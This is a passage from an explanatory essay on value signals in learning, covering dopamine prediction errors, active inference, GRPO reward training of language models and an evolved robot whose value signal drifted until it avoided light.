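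Sosis and Rubin (2025), in *Distinct dopaminergic spike-timing-dependent plasticity rules are suited to different functional roles*, address a related problem in models of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives many dopamine fibres. Like Edelman and Reeke's learning rule, their models combine a fading trace of activity at each synapse with a broadcast signal, dopamine. In the simplest version, synapses can grow stronger without limit. An older remedy makes increases smaller as a synapse nears its upper limit and makes decreases smaller as it nears its lower limit. This fails when dopamine can fall below its baseline, because a negative signal turns the intended decreases into increases.

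Sosis and Rubin tested three synaptic learning rules on two tasks: estimating how much reward to expect and choosing the better of two actions. No rule did well at both. If the same trade-off applies to real synapses, different brain regions may respond to the same broadcast signal in different ways.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

An effect called blocking shows that subtraction is closer to animal learning than addition. If a rat first learns that a light predicts food, and then the light and a sound come together before the same food, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. Subtraction explains this because the light already predicts the whole reward, so the sound gains 0.2 × (1 − 1) = 0. With addition, the sound would gain 0.2 × (1 + 1) = 0.4 on its first trial.

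Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, proposed that dopamine neurons broadcast this kind of error. They drew on recordings from monkeys that learned to touch a lever when a light came on, in return for fruit juice:

- Before training, the juice produced a short burst of firing in most of the neurons.
- After several days of training, the light produced the burst, and the expected juice produced none.
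- If the light came on but no juice followed, firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment when the juice was due.

If the juice is worth 1, the error when it arrives is 1 − 0 = 1 before training and 1 − 1 = 0 afterward. If the juice fails to arrive after training, the error is 0 − 1 = −1. The light produces a burst because it suddenly raises the prediction from 0 to 1.

Dopamine neurons were among Edelman's candidates for a value system, but their firing does not fit his account well. Darwin III's value cells kept responding to a successful reach after training, whereas dopamine neurons in monkeys stopped responding to juice once it was expected, even though it was presumably as good for the monkey as before. The neurons also responded similarly to apple and juice, but not in the same way to a puff of air or a drop of salt water, so they did not signal importance in general. New stimuli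 did excite them for a few presentations, which is closer to Edelman's broader idea of value.

The match with temporal-difference learning depended on an assumption about time. To produce a dip at the right moment, the model has to represent how long ago the light appeared, so Schultz and colleagues gave it a separate signal, with its own adjustable weight, for each time step after the light. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how a brain might do this.

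### What recent experiments support and dispute

The 1997 account did not explain how neurons could calculate a temporal difference. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, found a circuit in mice that does so. They used optogenetics, in which light activates genetically modified neurons, to stimulate a group of neurons in the striatum. Dopamine neurons responded mainly to changes in this stimulation, with a burst of firing when it began and a dip when it ended. Darwin X's designers had written a similar calculation into its learning rule.

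The mice in this test had no training, so they could not have learned the calculation from the task. In another test, Campbell and colleagues stimulated dopamine fibres after an odour instead of giving a natural reward. The odour gradually came to excite the dopamine neurons, and their activity dipped when the stimulation was left out. These learned responses were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water, perhaps because the artificial stimulation was so limited.

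Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, dispute a different part of the theory. They gave thirsty mice a tone followed by sugar water, with a gap of either 60 or 600 seconds between trials. Under the usual temporal-difference models, mice with the shorter gap should learn more in an hour because they experience ten times as many pairings, but they learned no more than the others.

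| Time between trials | Trials before the mice licked in response to the tone | Trials before the tone excited dopamine release |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 94 | 36 |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 3.6 |

Both groups needed about an hour and a half to learn to lick, counting only the gaps. A programmer could match this result by making the learning rate proportional to the time between rewards, but the standard theory gives no reason to do so. Burke and colleagues prefer a model of retrospective learning, in which a reward prompts the brain to learn which cues came before it. Researchers still dispute this model. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* reports that Qian and colleagues found that unannounced extra rewards weakened a learned association more than extra rewards announced by another cue, and took this as evidence for forward prediction. It replies that the mice may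 have treated the two cues as equivalent, which would have protected the original association.

Other experiments suggest that dopamine signals more than one kind of error. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right according to the pitch of a sound. Dopamine release in the rear of the striatum accompanied movements. It was large when the sound did not predict the movement and shrank as the pairing became familiar, but reward size did not significantly affect it. Stimulating dopamine release there biased mice toward repeating what they had done. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in rats also tracked errors in predicting neutral cues, before any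 reward was involved.

In their review *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) call the resemblance between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. They also think researchers will probably have to improve the temporal-difference theory substantially or abandon it. Edelman's idea that dopamine guides synaptic change has therefore lasted better than the idea that it carries the same signal everywhere.

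### Friston's later view of value

Karl Friston came to doubt that an explanation of behaviour should begin with reward. Friston, Adams and Montague argue that reward maximization is circular because it defines optimal behaviour as whatever maximizes value, and value as whatever optimal behaviour maximizes. Such a theory can describe behaviour without explaining where its standard of value comes from.

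Their alternative, active inference, starts with an organism's internal model of its world, which includes expectations about the states that the organism will occupy. The value of an observation is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it:

value = ln P(observation | model)

Suppose a fish's model assigns a probability of 0.9 to being in water and 0.1 to being on land. The value of water is then ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11, and the value of land is ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30. The fish returns to the water because being on land is surprising under its model. The calculation includes no separate reward for being wet.

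The paper applies this to a car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill and must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. A reward-based program usually has to learn this detour by trial and error. The simulated car instead starts with an accurate model of its world and the belief that it will end up parked on the hill. It then infers which movements would make that belief come true.

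The theory also explains why an organism might seek information. In another simulation, an eye scans a picture of a face, moving each time to the spot that should reduce uncertainty the most. At one point it moves to the forehead, which has few features. An upside-down or rotated face would have a nose or an eye there, so looking there helps rule out those possibilities.

If expectations replace rewards, we still have to explain where the expectations come from. Friston, Adams and Montague suggest that natural selection favours some models over others, much as Edelman said that it supplies innate value. They also cite a theorem that different combinations of expectations and cost functions can produce the same decisions, so we cannot always tell from behaviour alone which description is right.

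Their view does lead to a different account of dopamine. *Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference* (2015), by Friston, Thomas FitzGerald and Raymond Dolan, treats dopamine as representing confidence in beliefs about actions, not as a teaching signal. Simulated loss of dopamine made the program choose less well but did not stop it from learning, whereas losing the value signal would stop learning under the three-factor rule. The paper cites experiments in which dopamine loss mainly impaired performance, and attributes the learning that follows artificial stimulation to false inferences about the outcome. That explanation is harder to apply to the action signal that Greenstreet and colleagues found, because that signal reinforced repetition regardless of reward.

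### Rewards in the training of AI models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train large language models. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes one common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer receives a single number as its reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the group's rewards vary.

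Suppose a model writes four answers and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = 1.7, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.6. Training makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely.

As in the prediction-error account of dopamine, the signal depends on a comparison. If all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, just as expected juice produced no burst in the monkeys' neurons. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a training program that replaces such questions with new ones. Adding 10 to every reward would also change nothing, as *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) points out, whereas it would speed up every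 change if the value signal simply multiplied plasticity.

The baselines differ, however, because a monkey's expectation comes from earlier experience with the light, while GRPO compares an answer with other answers to the same question. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, is closer to temporal-difference learning because it learns to predict rewards. According to *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), predicting them typically requires a separate model about as large as the one being trained.

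The evaluation in GRPO comes from outside the model, from a source such as a program that checks a sum or another model that has learned which answers people prefer. In Edelman's theory, it comes from an inherited part of the same nervous system. The Darwin robots fall somewhere in between, since their designers chose the standard for evaluation.

A larger difference is how credit reaches each connection. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which resembles a broadcast. But the training program then uses backpropagation, which works backward through the network to calculate how a small change in each connection would affect the probability of the answer. If a connection was active but made a good answer less likely, training weakens it, whereas the three-factor rule would strengthen it as long as both neurons were active and the signal was positive.

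Both kinds of learning can go wrong if the evaluation is reliable only for the behaviour that existed when someone designed or trained it.

### The robot that learned to avoid light

Rohde and Di Paolo, in *"Value Signals" and Adaptation*, describe a simulated two-wheeled robot with a light sensor on each side. Each sensor could detect only whether light was present, not how bright or close it was. The researchers used artificial evolution to develop the robot's control networks, repeatedly copying and altering the more successful ones. They selected for moving toward lights and for producing a signal that tracked how close the robot was to them.

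They then examined one evolved robot whose strategy was simple and typical. Its signal followed its distance from the light surprisingly well, although the rule behind it made little sense on its own:

| Sensors that detected light | Value signal | What the robot was usually doing |
|---|---|---|
| None, or the right one only | About 0 | Searching for the light |
| Both | About 0.5 | Driving toward the light |
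| The left one only | About 0.8 | Circling the light |

The signal worked because of how the robot moved. It turned right until its left sensor detected the light, then approached in nearly straight stretches with short left turns between them. The straight stretches became shorter as it got closer, so it spent more time with only the left sensor active. When it arrived, it circled counterclockwise, which kept the light on its left. If the left sensor alone was active for 20% of one period and 60% of a later one, and both sensors were active the rest of the time, the average signal would rise from 0.56 to 0.68.

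Rohde and Di Paolo then fixed the network that produced this signal and let only the three connections from the sensors to the motors evolve, selecting for a high signal. The robot's light-seeking quickly deteriorated, and within 50 generations it was avoiding the light. A light can activate the left sensor alone from any distance, so the robot could get a high signal without approaching it. Rohde and Di Paolo call this change in what the signal rewards "semantic drift".

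Subtracting a prediction would not have solved the problem. The robot would only have learned to predict a misleading signal more accurately.

A further experiment suggests that the decline was so fast because small changes in movement easily spoiled the value signal. The researchers started with robots that were already good at finding lights, then evolved the value signal. They expected better results if the robots' movements could evolve too, but both light-seeking and the value signal were better on average when the movements stayed fixed.

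### Is a built-in judge too rigid?

Rohde and Di Paolo conclude that value systems face a dilemma. If a value signal depends on the behaviour it guides, changing the behaviour can change what the signal means. If designers or evolution protect the signal from such changes, it becomes a fixed standard that works only in situations the designers or the agent's ancestors met. The developmental psychologist Julie Rutkowska, whom they quote, asked whether a value system is a "vestigial ghost in the machine" and argued that flexible behaviour needs a more general-purpose kind of value. Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier, who favour value systems for robots, recognized a related trade-off, in which a very specific value system allows little flexibility and a very general one gives too little guidance.

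The experiment is strong evidence that a signal can track success without being a safe guide to learning. It is weaker evidence against value systems that evolved to guide learning, because Rohde and Di Paolo had selected their signal only for matching the robot's distance from the light. This selection did not favor signals that would stay reliable for robots that moved differently. In animals, natural selection would also act on the results of learning, and it would tend to remove a value system that led them to learn to avoid food. Darwin III's value cells also used a more robust measure, since they compared the positions of the hand and the object regardless of how the arm had moved.

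Acquired value partly answers the criticism that value systems are rigid. Rohde and Di Paolo describe value systems as unable to adapt through their own judgment, but the inputs to the 1994 value system did adapt in this way. An animal with acquired value can come to value things its ancestors never met, though these new values still depend on the innate ones. If the misled robot had also been able to acquire value, it could have learned to value any cue that came before a light on its left, which would have spread the mistake.

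Interacting value systems offer better protection. Rohde and Di Paolo note that Sporns and Edelman had allowed for this possibility, and Krichmar and Röhrbein (2013), in *Value and reward based learning in neurorobots*, list candidates including dopamine for reward, acetylcholine for attention and noradrenaline for vigilance. If the light-seeking robot also had a battery that charged near the light, and a full battery added 1 to its value signal, circling the light would earn 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, while keeping a distant light on the left would earn only 0.8. Rohde and Di Paolo object that a master value system to regulate the others would itself need explaining. The battery does not have to supervise anything, but its reading must stay accurate when the robot's behaviour changes. Signals from inside the body, such as blood sugar, may suit this role better than patterns on a light sensor.

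Evidence from real brains also limits how far the robot's case applies. In the robot's original network, the value signal had no effect on its movements. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* summarizes evidence that stimulating dopamine neurons in an animal's midbrain after an action can reinforce that action, and that inhibiting them can make natural rewards less reinforcing. These neurons therefore influence what the animal learns to do, as well as tracking success.

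Rohde and Di Paolo accept that such structures exist and matter for learning, but deny that they assess value by themselves. The circuit that Campbell and colleagues found gives this view some support. Dopamine changes how neurons in the striatum respond to cues, and those neurons in turn influence when dopamine neurons fire. The dopamine system does guide learning, but the signal it sends depends partly on the circuits it has already changed. Experiments on dopamine cannot show whether the same is true of the locus coeruleus and Edelman's other candidate value systems.
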